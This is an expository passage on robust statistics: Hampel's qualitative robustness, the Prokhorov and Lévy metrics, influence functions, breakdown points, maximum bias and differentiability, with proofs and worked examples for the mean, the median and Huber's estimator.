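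Let $P$ put weight 1/5 on each of the laboratory's lengths 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres. If the instrument drifts and every length comes out 0.05 too high, the Prokhorov distance between the old and new distributions is 0.05. If someone types 220 or even 2,000,000 for 2.2, the distance is 0.2. If both errors happen, the distance is still 0.2, the larger of the two. Contamination with a share $\varepsilon$ never moves a distribution by more than $\varepsilon$ in Prokhorov distance, whatever the bad data are.

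The Prokhorov distance depends on the units. In centimetres the drift is 5, and the distance is at its maximum of 1. But the unit does not affect which sequences converge, and a definition that only requires "some small enough $\varepsilon$" gives the same result in metres and centimetres. In classification data with labels $-1$ and $1$, a label cannot be slightly wrong, so every mislabelled example counts towards the share of large errors.

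Some familiar distances, such as the Kolmogorov distance, lack these properties. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest vertical gap between two distribution functions, and Nagy points out that it equals 1 between a point mass at 0 and a point mass at $1/k$, however large $k$ is. Rounding would therefore count as a total change of the data. The *Lévy metric* avoids this problem for data on the real line by also allowing horizontal shifts. It is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the distribution functions $F$ and $G$ satisfy $F(x - \varepsilon) - \varepsilon \le G(x) \le F(x + \varepsilon) + \varepsilon$ at every $x$. It never exceeds the Prokhorov metric, and convergence in either metric is equivalent to weak convergence. The Prokhorov metric also works for pairs $(x, y)$, images or any other data with a distance between them.

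### Hampel's definition

Let $T_n$ be the estimator for samples of size $n$, and let $\mathcal{L}_P(T_n)$ be the distribution of the estimate when the $n$ observations are independent draws from $P$. The sequence of estimators is *qualitatively robust at $P$* if for every $\rho > 0$ there is an $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, for every distribution $Q$,

$$d_{\mathrm{Pro}}(P, Q) \le \varepsilon \quad \Longrightarrow \quad d_{\mathrm{Pro}}\big(\mathcal{L}_P(T_n), \mathcal{L}_Q(T_n)\big) \le \rho \quad \text{for all } n.$$

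It is qualitatively robust if this holds at every $P$. The $\varepsilon$ may depend on $P$ and on the tolerance $\rho$, but the same $\varepsilon$ must work for all sample sizes.

The definition compares distributions of estimates because estimates vary from sample to sample, even under the same $P$. A difference between one estimate from $P$ and one from $Q$ may therefore be due to sampling alone. Comparing distributions also detects contamination that leaves the estimate right on average but makes it much more variable. Since the definition uses only $T_n$, it applies to methods that are not fixed functionals of the empirical distribution, such as those that change $\lambda$ with the sample size.

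If $\varepsilon$ could depend on $n$, the definition would exclude hardly any estimator. With a share $\varepsilon$ of contamination, a sample of size $n$ contains no bad observations with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the distribution of any estimator changes by at most $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$. This bound is below 0.1 for $\varepsilon = 2\%$ when $n = 5$, but when $n = 1000$, $\varepsilon$ must be about $0.01\%$. A fragile estimator can therefore be stable in small samples only because they probably contain no bad observations. With a single $\varepsilon$ for all $n$, the estimator must also be stable in samples large enough that they almost certainly contain some.

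Hampel gave two closely related definitions of qualitative robustness in 1971. Peter Huber later required the implication to hold only from some sample size $n_0$ onwards. Zähle (2015), in *Qualitative robustness of statistical functionals under strong mixing*, adopts Huber's version because it extends more easily to dependent observations.

### The theorem and its proof

The definition is awkward to check directly because it involves the distribution of the estimate at every sample size. Hampel's theorem gives a sufficient condition on the functional alone. A functional $T$ is *weakly continuous* at $P$ if $T(P^{(k)})$ converges to $T(P)$ whenever $P^{(k)}$ converges weakly to $P$. If each estimate $T_n$ is $T$ applied to the empirical distribution, and $T$ is weakly continuous at every distribution, then the sequence of estimates is qualitatively robust. Weak continuity at a single $P$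 is enough for Huber's version of robustness at that $P$.

The proof has a probabilistic part, which does not involve the estimator, followed by a short continuity argument. Fix $P$ and $\rho$, and write $Q_n$ for the empirical distribution of $n$ draws from $Q$.

The probabilistic part shows that $Q_n$ is close to $Q$ once $n$ is large, and that the same $n$ works for every $Q$ near $P$. Assume that the data live in a complete separable metric space, such as the space of real vectors of a fixed length. Complete means that every Cauchy sequence has a limit in the space, and separable means that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily near every point. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some compact set then contains all but at most $\varepsilon$ of the mass of $P$, and finitely many balls of radius $\varepsilon$, say $m$ of them, cover that set. If $Q$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $P$, balls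 with the same centres and twice the radius contain all but at most $2\varepsilon$ of the mass of $Q$. Removing the overlaps leaves $m$ disjoint cells, each at most $4\varepsilon$ across.

Within a cell of probability $q$, the proportion of the sample differs from $q$ by at most $\sqrt{q/n}$ on average. Summed over all cells, the average difference is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, so the sum exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\sqrt{m/n}/\varepsilon$. When it does not exceed $\varepsilon$, every set $A$ satisfies

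$$Q(A) \le Q_n(A^{4\varepsilon}) + 3\varepsilon.$$

Here $2\varepsilon$ accounts for the mass outside the cells and another $\varepsilon$ for replacing probabilities by sample proportions. Any cell that meets $A$ lies inside $A^{4\varepsilon}$, so $d_{\mathrm{Pro}}(Q, Q_n) \le 4\varepsilon$. The probability bound contains $m$, $n$ and $\varepsilon$, but not $Q$.

Now continuity comes in. Choose $\varepsilon$ so small that every distribution within $5\varepsilon$ of $P$ gives an estimate within $\rho/2$ of $T(P)$. Choose $n_0$ so large that $\sqrt{m/n_0}/\varepsilon \le \rho/2$. For any $Q$ within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ and any $n \ge n_0$, the triangle inequality gives

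$$d_{\mathrm{Pro}}(P, Q_n) \le d_{\mathrm{Pro}}(P, Q) + d_{\mathrm{Pro}}(Q, Q_n) \le 5\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1 - \rho/2$. With the same probability, then, the estimate $T(Q_n)$ lies within $\rho/2$ of $T(P)$.

The last step is to compare the distributions of the estimates. If a random quantity lies within $\rho/2$ of a fixed value with probability at least $1-\rho/2$, then by the pairing description of the Prokhorov metric, its distribution is within $\rho/2$ of the point mass at that value. The estimate $T_n$ satisfies this condition with fixed value $T(P)$ under $Q$, and also under $P$, since $P$ is itself one of the distributions near $P$. So $\mathcal{L}_Q(T_n)$ and $\mathcal{L}_P(T_n)$ are both within $\rho/2$ of the point mass at $T(P)$, and by the triangle inequality they are within $\rho$ of each other.

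The restriction to distributions $Q$ near $P$ is necessary in the probabilistic part. Let $Q$ be uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to $N$, with $N$ far larger than $n$. The numbers missing from the sample have total probability at least $1 - n/N$ under $Q$, and each is at least 1 away from every sample point, so $d_{\mathrm{Pro}}(Q, Q_n)$ is at least $1 - n/N$. No single $n$ makes this distance small for all $N$. Cuevas and Romo (1991), in *On Robustness Properties of Bootstrap Approximations*, remarked that they had found no uniform convergence result for the Prokhorov metric, and worked with the Lévy metric on the real line, where convergence is uniform over all distributions. Nagy's proof also uses the Lévy metric on the real line. Zähle explicitly assumes uniform convergence, so his version covers any distance and any class of data sources for which this assumption can be verified.

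The proof is of little use for estimating practical sample sizes because the number of cells $m$ can be very large. Data spread over a unit cube in $d$ dimensions need on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ cells, which is ten billion for ten inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A particular estimator may stabilize at a much smaller sample size, but proving this requires a separate argument.

Another limitation comes from comparing both distributions with a single point. As $n$ grows, the spread of the estimate shrinks towards zero with or without contamination, so an estimator can be qualitatively robust even if contamination triples its variance in large samples. Likewise, a shift of 0.01 counts as small even at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, where it is ten times the standard error of the mean of data with standard deviation 1.

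### Small samples

The proof covers only $n \ge n_0$, while Hampel's definition includes every $n$. For smaller $n$, it is enough that $T_n$ is a continuous function of the $n$ data points. If each draw from $P$ is paired with a draw from $Q$ as before, the two points in every pair lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. When they do and $\varepsilon$ is small, a continuous $T_n$ gives nearly the same estimate for both samples. Each $n$ below $n_0$ therefore has its own admissible $\varepsilon$, and the smallest of these finitely many values works for all of them.

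If $T$ is weakly continuous everywhere, $T_n$ is continuous in the data, because moving every point by less than $\varepsilon$ moves the empirical distribution by less than $\varepsilon$. The converse is false. The median functional is not weakly continuous at the empirical distribution of the four lengths 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, where every value between 1.9 and 2.0 is a median. But the median is still a continuous function of the four numbers, since it never moves further than the largest shift among them, so the small-sample argument works for it too.

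An estimator with a jump can fail this condition for small $n$ but satisfy it for large $n$. Suppose a rule returns the median when it has two or more observations, but with only one it returns 1 if the observation exceeds 2.0 and 0 otherwise. If the source often produces exactly 2.0, an arbitrarily small upward drift will often change the answer at $n = 1$ from 0 to 1. Huber's version allows this, which seems reasonable when nobody intends to use the method on one observation.

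### The converse

A qualitatively robust estimator comes from a weakly continuous functional if the estimator is also consistent. More precisely, if the estimate $T(Q_n)$ converges in probability to $T(Q)$ for every $Q$ in some neighbourhood of $P$, then robustness at $P$ implies that $T$ is weakly continuous at $P$.

Given $\rho < 1$, by robustness there is an $\varepsilon$ such that whenever $Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $P$, $\mathcal{L}_P(T_n)$ and $\mathcal{L}_Q(T_n)$ are within $\rho$ of each other for all $n$. As $n$ goes to infinity, the first distribution converges to the point mass at $T(P)$ and the second to the point mass at $T(Q)$, by consistency. The Prokhorov distance between two point masses is the smaller of 1 and the distance between the points. Since $\rho < 1$, $T(Q)$ is therefore within $\rho$ of $T(P)$.

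The implication can fail without consistency, because an estimator uses $T$ only at empirical distributions, and the values of $T$ elsewhere need not describe what the estimator converges to. An example is the functional that equals the median at every empirical distribution and 7 at all other distributions. (Nagy uses a similar device with the mean to illustrate a different point.) The estimator is the ordinary sample median, which is robust at the standard normal distribution, but the functional is discontinuous there. The empirical distributions of standard normal samples converge weakly to the normal distribution and their medians approach 0, while the functional equals 7 at the limit.

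Taken together, the two directions make weak continuity and qualitative robustness equivalent for consistent estimators.

### The mean and the median

The mean is not weakly continuous at any $P$. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the mass to the point $M = \mu + 1/\varepsilon$ changes the mean by 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is, but changes the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ in the Prokhorov metric. The sample mean is consistent by the law of large numbers, so by the converse of Hampel's theorem it is not qualitatively robust either. *Domains of weak continuity of statistical functionals with a view toward robust statistics* (Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle, 2015) gives the example of a sample with $n - 1$ zeros and one value equal to $n$. Its mean is 1 for every $n$, although the empirical distributions converge weakly to a point mass at 0.

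The failure is visible only in large samples. Let $P$ be standard normal, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $M = 1000$. Then 99% of samples of size 10 contain no bad value and have an ordinary mean. A sample of a million contains about a thousand bad values, and its mean is 1, give or take 0.03. Without them, the mean would be within a few thousandths of 0.

All this assumes that $M$ can be arbitrarily far out. If a data-entry form rejects lengths outside the range 0 to 10 metres, the mean is the integral of a bounded continuous function, so it is weakly continuous and qualitatively robust. Yet when the true mean is 2 metres, 5% of entries at the upper limit still raise it by 0.4 metres. Much of the data in machine learning, such as pixel values, is bounded in this way, which makes qualitative robustness easier to obtain and therefore less informative. Restricting the possible distributions has a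 similar effect. Krätschmer and colleagues show that the mean is robust if both the intended and the actual source are exponential distributions, but this assumption rules out the typing error.

The median passes at every $P$ that has only one median $m$. To see this, take any $\eta > 0$. Uniqueness means that $F(m - \eta) < \tfrac12 < F(m + \eta)$, so there is some room on both sides of one half. Suppose $G$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $F$ in the Lévy metric, with $\varepsilon$ smaller than that room. Then

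$$G(m + \eta + \varepsilon) \ge F(m + \eta) - \varepsilon > \tfrac12,$$

so the median of $G$ is at most $m + \eta + \varepsilon$, and the same reasoning from below shows that it is at least $m - \eta - \varepsilon$. For the standard normal distribution and $\eta = 0.1$, the room is 0.0398. Every distribution within 0.039 of the standard normal therefore has its median within 0.139 of zero.

The sample median is not qualitatively robust where the median is not unique. Suppose again that half the mass lies between $-2$ and $-1$ and half between 1 and 2. For odd $n$, the sample median is positive or negative with equal probability at every sample size. With 1% contamination on the right, it is positive in 51% of samples at $n = 11$ and in 99.9% at $n = 100{,}001$. Smaller contamination has the same effect in larger samples. The converse does not apply because the sample median is not consistent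 at this $P$, so one has to look at its distributions directly.

Clarke (2009), in *A remark on robustness and weak continuity of M-estimators*, compares Tukey's biweight estimator of location, which is robust at every distribution in a neighbourhood of the parametric model, with the median, which is not. The median fails because distributions without a unique median exist arbitrarily close to the normal. For a normal distribution centred at 0, moving all the mass between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ to the nearer end of that interval shifts no value by more than 0.01, but makes every point of the interval a median. The practical harm is slight, since the sample median jumps only across a gap of width 0.02, and Hampel's condition fails only for tolerances $\rho$ below that width.

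Huber's estimator avoids the gap problem as well. Cuevas and Romo prove that an M-estimator of location with a bounded, non-decreasing $\psi$ is uniformly continuous on a neighbourhood of $P$ if its estimating equation has exactly one solution for every distribution there. With Huber's $\psi$, the equation can have more than one solution only if no data lie within $k$ of any of them, which cannot happen near the normal distribution.

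### Estimates that are functions

One can apply Hampel's original definition to a learning method's prediction $f(x)$ at each input $x$ separately, since each prediction is a single number. The admissible $\varepsilon$ could then differ between inputs and come arbitrarily close to zero, in which case no level of contamination would be safe for all predictions at once.

In 1988, Antonio Cuevas extended qualitative robustness to estimates in any complete separable metric space. The definition stays the same, because the Prokhorov metric needs only a distance between possible estimates, which can be functions. The theorem also still holds, because the proof above uses only the estimate's distance from $T(P)$, not its dimension. Krätschmer and colleagues attribute both the theorem and the converse in this generality to Cuevas.

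The setting also covers estimates other than predictors. Cuevas and Sanz (1990), in *Robustez cualitativa en regiones de confianza*, treat a confidence region as an estimate whose value is a compact set. They measure the distance between two regions with the Hausdorff metric, which is small when every point of each region is close to some point of the other. Cuevas and Romo treat the *bootstrap*, which approximates the distribution of an estimator by drawing new samples from the observed data, as an estimate whose value is a probability distribution. They show that the bootstrap is qualitatively robust if $T$ is uniformly continuous near $P$, a stronger requirement than the continuity that suffices for the estimator itself.

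For a learning method, the meaning of a robustness guarantee depends on how the distance between functions is measured. Two functions can have a small average squared difference and still differ greatly at rare inputs. For support vector machines, Hable and Christmann use the norm of the Hilbert space $H$ that contains the learned function. Like every Hilbert space, $H$ is complete, and it is separable when the kernel is bounded and continuous. With the Gaussian kernel, two functions in $H$ differ at every input by at most their distance in $H$, so robustness in this norm covers all predictions at once.

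### A property without a rate

Qualitative robustness is a yes-or-no property, and an estimator can have it even if very little contamination moves the estimate far. Let $P$ put 49.95% of its mass evenly between $-2$ and $-1$, the same between 1 and 2, and the remaining 0.1% evenly between $-1$ and 1. $P$ has the unique median 0, so the sample median is qualitatively robust at $P$. But 0.2% contamination on the right moves the median past 1. The definition requires a suitable $\varepsilon > 0$ for each $\rho$, but that $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. In this example, qualitative robustness therefore gives no useful guarantee at the 5 to 10% of wrong values that Hampel considered normal.

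Zähle objects that weak continuity also divides functionals sharply into robust and non-robust ones, although two non-robust functionals may react quite differently to a change in the data. The mean and the variance are both non-robust, but an outlier distorts the variance much more. He therefore repeats the continuity test with stricter distances between data distributions, which also compare the sizes of the tails, and ranks functionals by how strict the distance has to be before they pass. The mean then ranks as more robust than the variance. *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* (2014) likewise sorts estimators by degree of robustness, using a definition for general statistical models that reduces to Hampel's in particular nonparametric models.

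These objections are fair if one expects a measure of quality, but Hampel's purpose was more limited. He wanted to identify procedures whose results can shift by a fixed amount, given enough data, because of an arbitrarily small error in the source of the data. Nagy therefore calls the property a minimal criterion that any reasonably robust method must meet, and turns to numerical measures for the degree of robustness. Hampel gave one such measure in the same 1971 paper, the breakdown point, defined as the smallest share of contamination that can move an estimate arbitrarily far.

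## How the two notions relate, and what holds at a fixed share of bad data

An estimator can have bounded influence and still have a breakdown point of zero. One example is the square of the mean, $T(P) = \left(\int x\,dP(x)\right)^2$, when $P$ has mean zero. Contamination with a share $\varepsilon$ at the point $z$ moves the mean to $\varepsilon z$ and $T$ from 0 to $\varepsilon^2 z^2$. Dividing the change in $T$ by $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon z^2$, which tends to zero as $\varepsilon \to 0$ for every fixed $z$. The influence function is therefore zero everywhere, and so is the gross-error sensitivity. Yet 1% contamination at $z = 1000$ moves the mean to 10 and $T$ to 100.

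At $z = 1000$, the influence function is a good guide only for much smaller shares of bad data. Keeping $T$ below 0.01 requires $\varepsilon$ to be less than one in ten thousand, or less than one in ten million at $z = 1{,}000{,}000$. No positive $\varepsilon$ keeps $T$ below 0.01 for every $z$. With $z = 1/\varepsilon$, the squared sample mean converges to 1 instead of 0, so the estimator, like the mean, is not qualitatively robust at $P$.

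This example works only where the mean is zero. At a distribution with mean $\mu$, the influence function of the squared mean is $2\mu(z - \mu)$, which is unbounded unless $\mu = 0$. But some functionals have bounded influence at every distribution and are not qualitatively robust. Let $T(P)$ be the probability that two independent draws from $P$ are equal. Its influence function is $2\big(P(\{z\}) - T(P)\big)$, which lies between $-2$ and $2$. For rolls of a fair die, $T(P) = 1/6$. If we add to each roll a random error spread evenly between $-0.001$ and $0.001$, no two values are equal any more and $T$ drops to 0, although the distribution has moved by at most 0.001 in the Prokhorov metric. The influence function does not capture this drop because it measures the effect of contaminating a small share of the observations, and here every observation changes slightly.

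### Unbounded influence in a qualitatively robust estimator

The *normal-scores estimator* of a centre is an example in the other direction. For a trial centre $t$, one ranks the $n$ observations by their distance from $t$. The observation with rank $R$ gets the score

$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12 + \frac{R}{2(n+1)}\right),$$

with a minus sign if it lies below $t$. Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, so the score is roughly the distance from the centre at which a standard normal sample would have its observation of rank $R$. The estimate is the $t$ at which the scores add up to zero.

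At the standard normal distribution with $t = 0$, the score of a point $z$ in a large sample is $z$. The influence function is therefore $z$, the same as for the mean. It is unbounded, and the estimator is fully efficient.

But the score depends on the rank, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the sample can occupy only a share $\varepsilon$ of the ranks. Even if the bad points take all the highest ranks, the sum of their scores divided by $n$ is at most

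$$\int_{1-\varepsilon}^{1} \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+u}{2}\right) du = 2\varphi(q), \qquad q = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This is 0.029 for $\varepsilon = 1\%$, and it goes to zero with $\varepsilon$. A bad value of 1000 has no more effect than one just outside the rest of the data.

Small errors in all the observations also have little effect on the estimate. Raising an observation never lowers the estimate, and shifting the whole sample by $\delta$ shifts the estimate by $\delta$. So if no observation moves by more than $\delta$, the estimate moves by at most $\delta$. Since both kinds of error have a small effect, the functional is weakly continuous at the normal distribution, and the estimator is qualitatively robust there.

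The estimate can move arbitrarily far once the scores of the bad points total more than those of the good points. All the scores total $2\varphi(0)$, so at the breakdown point the bad points account for half of that, and $\varphi(q) = \varphi(0)/2$. This gives $q = \sqrt{2\ln 2} = 1.177$ and a breakdown point of $2(1 - \Phi(1.177)) = 0.239$. The mean has the same influence function at the normal distribution, but its breakdown point is zero.

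The unbounded influence matters at very small shares. Contamination far to the right moves the estimate by about 0.030 if its share $\varepsilon$ is 1%, and by about 0.0036 if it is 0.1%. The shift per unit of contamination therefore rises from 3.0 to 3.6, and it reaches 5.1 at one part in a million. This ratio grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but only like $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$, so the shift itself still goes to zero.

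### Maximum bias and breakdown point

Neither notion gives a number for 5% or 10% of bad data. The *maximum bias* does. It is the largest change that a share $\varepsilon$ of contamination can cause,

$$b(\varepsilon) = \sup_Q \big\| T\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q\big) - T(P) \big\|,$$

and the *breakdown point* is the smallest share at which it becomes infinite:

$$\varepsilon^* = \inf\{\varepsilon : b(\varepsilon) = \infty\}.$$

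In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalled how he came to these definitions in his thesis. He used the influence function as engineers use a first-order expansion, and wanted to know roughly how far from the model it remained useful. The simplest idea was to use the distance to the nearest point where the functional becomes infinite. His 1971 definition measures that distance in the Prokhorov metric, which he called "somewhat awkward" and often unnecessary, though he added that one has to be ready to return to it.

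David Donoho and Peter Huber (1983) popularised a version of the breakdown point for samples that needs no probability. It is the smallest share $k/n$ of the observations that, when replaced by arbitrary values, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of the five lengths 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, this share is 1/5. Replacing two lengths leaves the median between 1.8 and 2.2, but replacing three can move it anywhere, so its breakdown point is 3/5. For $n$ observations, Davies and Gather (2007) give the median's breakdown point as $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$ in *The Breakdown Point*, which approaches 1/2 in large samples. Huber (1984) showed in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that M-estimators of a centre with a symmetric loss and a bounded, non-decreasing $\psi$ also reach 1/2.

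A measure of spread is useless if it grows to infinity or shrinks to zero, so *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) uses separate breakdown points for explosion and implosion. The breakdown point can depend on the data as well as on the estimator. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven values in which 1.3 occurs five times. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the observations from their own median, is positive for this sample. Changing one value from 1.0 to 1.3 makes it zero, so its breakdown point at this sample is 1/11. If all eleven values were different, it would be 5/11.

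A high breakdown point is harder to get with many parameters. Suppose a distribution puts mass 1/3 on each corner of an equilateral triangle, and an estimator of its centre must follow every rotation, shift and linear stretching of the data. By symmetry, it must return the middle of the triangle. If one corner moves to infinity, the triangle is still a stretched version of the original, so the estimate must move too. No such estimator has a breakdown point above 1/3 at this distribution, and Davies and Gather extend the argument to $1/(k+1)$ in $k$ dimensions. Hampel credits Ricardo Maronna with a bound of essentially one over the dimension, or about 1% in a hundred dimensions, for the usual well-behaved estimators that follow all such transformations, including in regression. Hampel preferred not to require estimators to follow these transformations exactly, because gross errors often affect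 a single coordinate and don't follow the model's symmetries.

A breakdown point of 1/2 also doesn't guarantee accuracy at smaller shares of bad data. The median has this breakdown point, but 0.2% contamination moved it past 1 in the earlier example, where only 0.1% of the distribution's mass was between $-1$ and 1. And an estimate with a bounded range, such as a correlation, can never go to infinity. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) replaces infinity with a threshold the user chooses, and includes Donoho and Huber's definition as a special case. This seems closer to what a user wants to know, since a change of only half a unit may reverse a decision.

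### How good is the linear prediction?

If the influence function described the effect of contamination exactly, the maximum bias would be $\varepsilon$ times the gross-error sensitivity $\gamma^*$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, contamination at any point $z$ changes the estimate by about $\varepsilon$ times the influence of $z$, and the maximum bias is at least as large as this change. So for small $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon\gamma^*$ is in effect a lower bound on the maximum bias. Whether it is also an upper bound depends on the estimator.

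For the median at the standard normal distribution one can compare the two exactly. The median moves furthest when all the bad data lie far to one side, and the equation that led to its influence function then gives

$$b(\varepsilon) = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

The corresponding figures for Huber's estimator with $k = 1.345$ follow from its estimating equation with all the bad data far to one side.

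| Share of bad data | Median, $\varepsilon\gamma^*$ | Median, maximum bias | Huber, $\varepsilon\gamma^*$ | Huber, maximum bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.082 | 0.086 |
| 20% | 0.251 | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.416 |
| 40% | 0.501 | 0.967 | 0.655 | 1.247 |

With 5% bad data, the linear prediction of the median's maximum bias is about 5% too low, and with 40% it is barely half the true value. Hampel's rule of thumb was that linear extrapolation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. This is slightly optimistic for the median. At a quarter of its breakdown point (12.5% bad data), the prediction is 0.157 and the maximum bias is 0.180. At half (25%), they are 0.313 and 0.431.

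More data will not reduce a bias of 0.066. The standard error of the median on clean normal data is $1.253/\sqrt n$, which falls below 0.066 at about 360 observations. In larger samples, 5% contamination, if badly placed, can cause a larger error in the median than sampling does.

No estimator can have a smaller maximum bias than the median here. To see this, we start with two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at $b$ and $-b$, where $b = b(\varepsilon)$ is the median's maximum bias. At each $x$, we multiply the larger of the two densities by $1-\varepsilon$. The result integrates to $(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 2\Phi(b) = 1$, so it is a probability density. It is everywhere at least $1-\varepsilon$ times each normal density, so a data source with this density is a contaminated version of both distributions. In large samples, any estimator applied to this source misses at least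 one of the two centres by at least $b$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, $b$ goes to infinity.

These figures assume that the bad data replace good data at random. An adversary who can choose which observations to replace can do more damage. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) treats this as a separate kind of corruption and allows any distribution within *total variation* distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$, where total variation is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set. A share $\varepsilon$ of the mass can then move from anywhere to anywhere. Moving 5% of a standard normal distribution from the left half to far on the right shifts the median to $\Phi^{-1}(0.55) = 0.126$, almost twice the bias under contamination.

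No such simple formula is known for most learning methods, because one has to search over all $Q$ and compute the estimate for each. For models of categorical data, *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) derives upper and lower bounds on the maximum bias, both computable directly from the model. Explicit bounds also exist for kernel methods.

### Kinds of differentiability

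The squared mean and the median differ in how the error of the linear prediction depends on $Q$. Write this error, relative to $\varepsilon$, as

$$r(\varepsilon, Q) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left\| T\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q\big) - T(P) - \varepsilon \int \mathrm{IF}(z; T, P)\,dQ(z) \right\|.$$

With a linear Gâteaux derivative, $r(\varepsilon, Q)$ goes to zero as $\varepsilon \to 0$ for each fixed $Q$, but the convergence may be slower for worse $Q$. For the squared mean with $Q$ a point mass at $z$, $r(\varepsilon, Q) = \varepsilon z^2$. This goes to zero for every fixed $z$, but at any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ a large enough $z$ makes it as large as we like.

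*Fréchet differentiability* rules this out. The functional must have a linear approximation whose error is small compared with the distance between the distributions, uniformly over all distributions at that distance. Contamination with a share $\varepsilon$ moves $P$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the Prokhorov, Kolmogorov and total variation distances. With any of these, $r(\varepsilon, Q)$ therefore goes to zero at a common rate for all $Q$, and

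$$b(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\gamma^* + o(\varepsilon),$$

where $o(\varepsilon)$ stands for a remainder that vanishes faster than $\varepsilon$.

One can see this uniformity directly for Huber's estimator. Let the centre of $P$ be 0. With contamination, the estimate $t$ solves

$$(1-\varepsilon)\int \psi(x-t)\,dP(x) + \varepsilon\int \psi(x-t)\,dQ(x) = 0.$$

Since $|\psi| \le k$, the second term is at most $\varepsilon k$, so $t$ is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ for every $Q$. Since $\psi$ has slope at most 1, replacing $\psi(x-t)$ by $\psi(x)$ in that term changes it by at most $\varepsilon|t|$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2$. The first integral is $-Dt$ up to another error of order $\varepsilon^2$, where $D$ is the denominator of the influence function. Solving for $t$ gives $t = \varepsilon \int \psi\,dQ / D$, with an error of order $\varepsilon^2$ that does not depend on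 where the bad data are.

For the median this argument fails because $\psi$ jumps. With 5% contamination at $z = 0.01$, the influence function predicts a shift of 0.063, but the median moves only to 0.01, where the bad data are. For any $\varepsilon$, contamination close enough to the centre makes the prediction wrong by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, so the median is not Fréchet differentiable in any of the three distances. Its maximum bias still satisfies $b(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\gamma^* + o(\varepsilon)$, because the prediction is too large near the centre and the worst contamination lies elsewhere. Fréchet differentiability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a correct first-order bias bound.

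*Hadamard differentiability* lies between the two. It requires a common rate only over each compact set of directions $Q - P$. In the Kolmogorov distance, any two different point masses are a distance 1 apart, so a compact set can contain only finitely many of them, and the common rate need not hold over all possible bad points at once. The condition does suit sampling error. If the true distribution function is continuous, $\sqrt n$ times the difference between the empirical and true distribution functions approaches a random continuous function as $n$ grows, and this limit lies in a compact set with probability as close to 1 as one likes. The median is Hadamard differentiable for directions that converge to continuous functions, provided the density is continuous and positive at the median. This is enough to prove that the sample median is approximately normal in large samples.

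Fréchet differentiability can also imply both of Hampel's notions. If it holds in the Prokhorov metric and the influence function is bounded and continuous, then both $\int \mathrm{IF}\,dQ$ and the remainder go to zero whenever $Q$ converges weakly to $P$. The functional is therefore weakly continuous at $P$, which makes it qualitatively robust in Huber's version of the definition. Huber's estimator at the normal distribution is an example.

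### Stability without accuracy

All of these criteria compare an estimate with what the same estimator would have returned on clean data. If $\theta$ is the true value and $P'$ the contaminated distribution, then

$$|T(P') - \theta| \le |T(P') - T(P)| + |T(P) - \theta|.$$

The criteria concern only the first term on the right. For the estimator that always returns 7, this term is zero at every share of contamination, so the estimator never breaks down, but its error is $|7 - \theta|$ with or without bad data. A less extreme example is an estimator that returns a tenth of the median. Its gross-error sensitivity and maximum bias are a tenth of the median's, but it returns 1 on clean normal data centred at 10.

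Requiring the estimate to shift with the data excludes both. Davies and Gather prove that, under this requirement, no estimator of a centre has a breakdown point above 1/2 in large samples. Suppose half of a sample is moved up by a huge amount $c$. Shifting this whole altered sample down by $c$ gives the original sample with the other half moved down by $c$. The estimates from the two altered samples must therefore differ by $c$, so at least one of them is far from the original estimate. Without the requirement there is no such bound, and a high breakdown point may mean only that the estimator hardly uses the data.

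### What each criterion guarantees

In the table, "change" means the change in the functional, which is the effect of contamination in large samples. Only qualitative robustness also covers the distribution of the estimate in finite samples.

| Criterion at $P$ | Share of bad data | Which changes to the data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded influence | limit as $\varepsilon \to 0$ | contamination at one fixed point at a time | change per unit of $\varepsilon$ is at most $\gamma^*$ in the limit |
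| Hadamard differentiability | limit as $\varepsilon \to 0$ | contamination in directions from a compact set | linear prediction holds at a common rate over that set |
| Fréchet differentiability with bounded influence | small $\varepsilon$, size unspecified | contamination by any $Q$ | change is at most $\varepsilon\gamma^* + o(\varepsilon)$ |
| Qualitative robustness | some $\varepsilon > 0$ for each tolerance $\rho$, size unspecified | any distribution within Prokhorov distance $\varepsilon$, including small errors in all observations | distribution of the estimate moves by at most $\rho$ for all $n$ (from some $n_0$ on in Huber's version) |
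| Maximum bias $b(\varepsilon)$ | the chosen $\varepsilon$ | contamination by any $Q$ | change is at most $b(\varepsilon)$ |
| Breakdown point $\varepsilon^*$ | every $\varepsilon < \varepsilon^*$ | contamination by any $Q$ | change is bounded, possibly by a very large number |

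## Extensions to heavy-tailed losses, other models and dependent data

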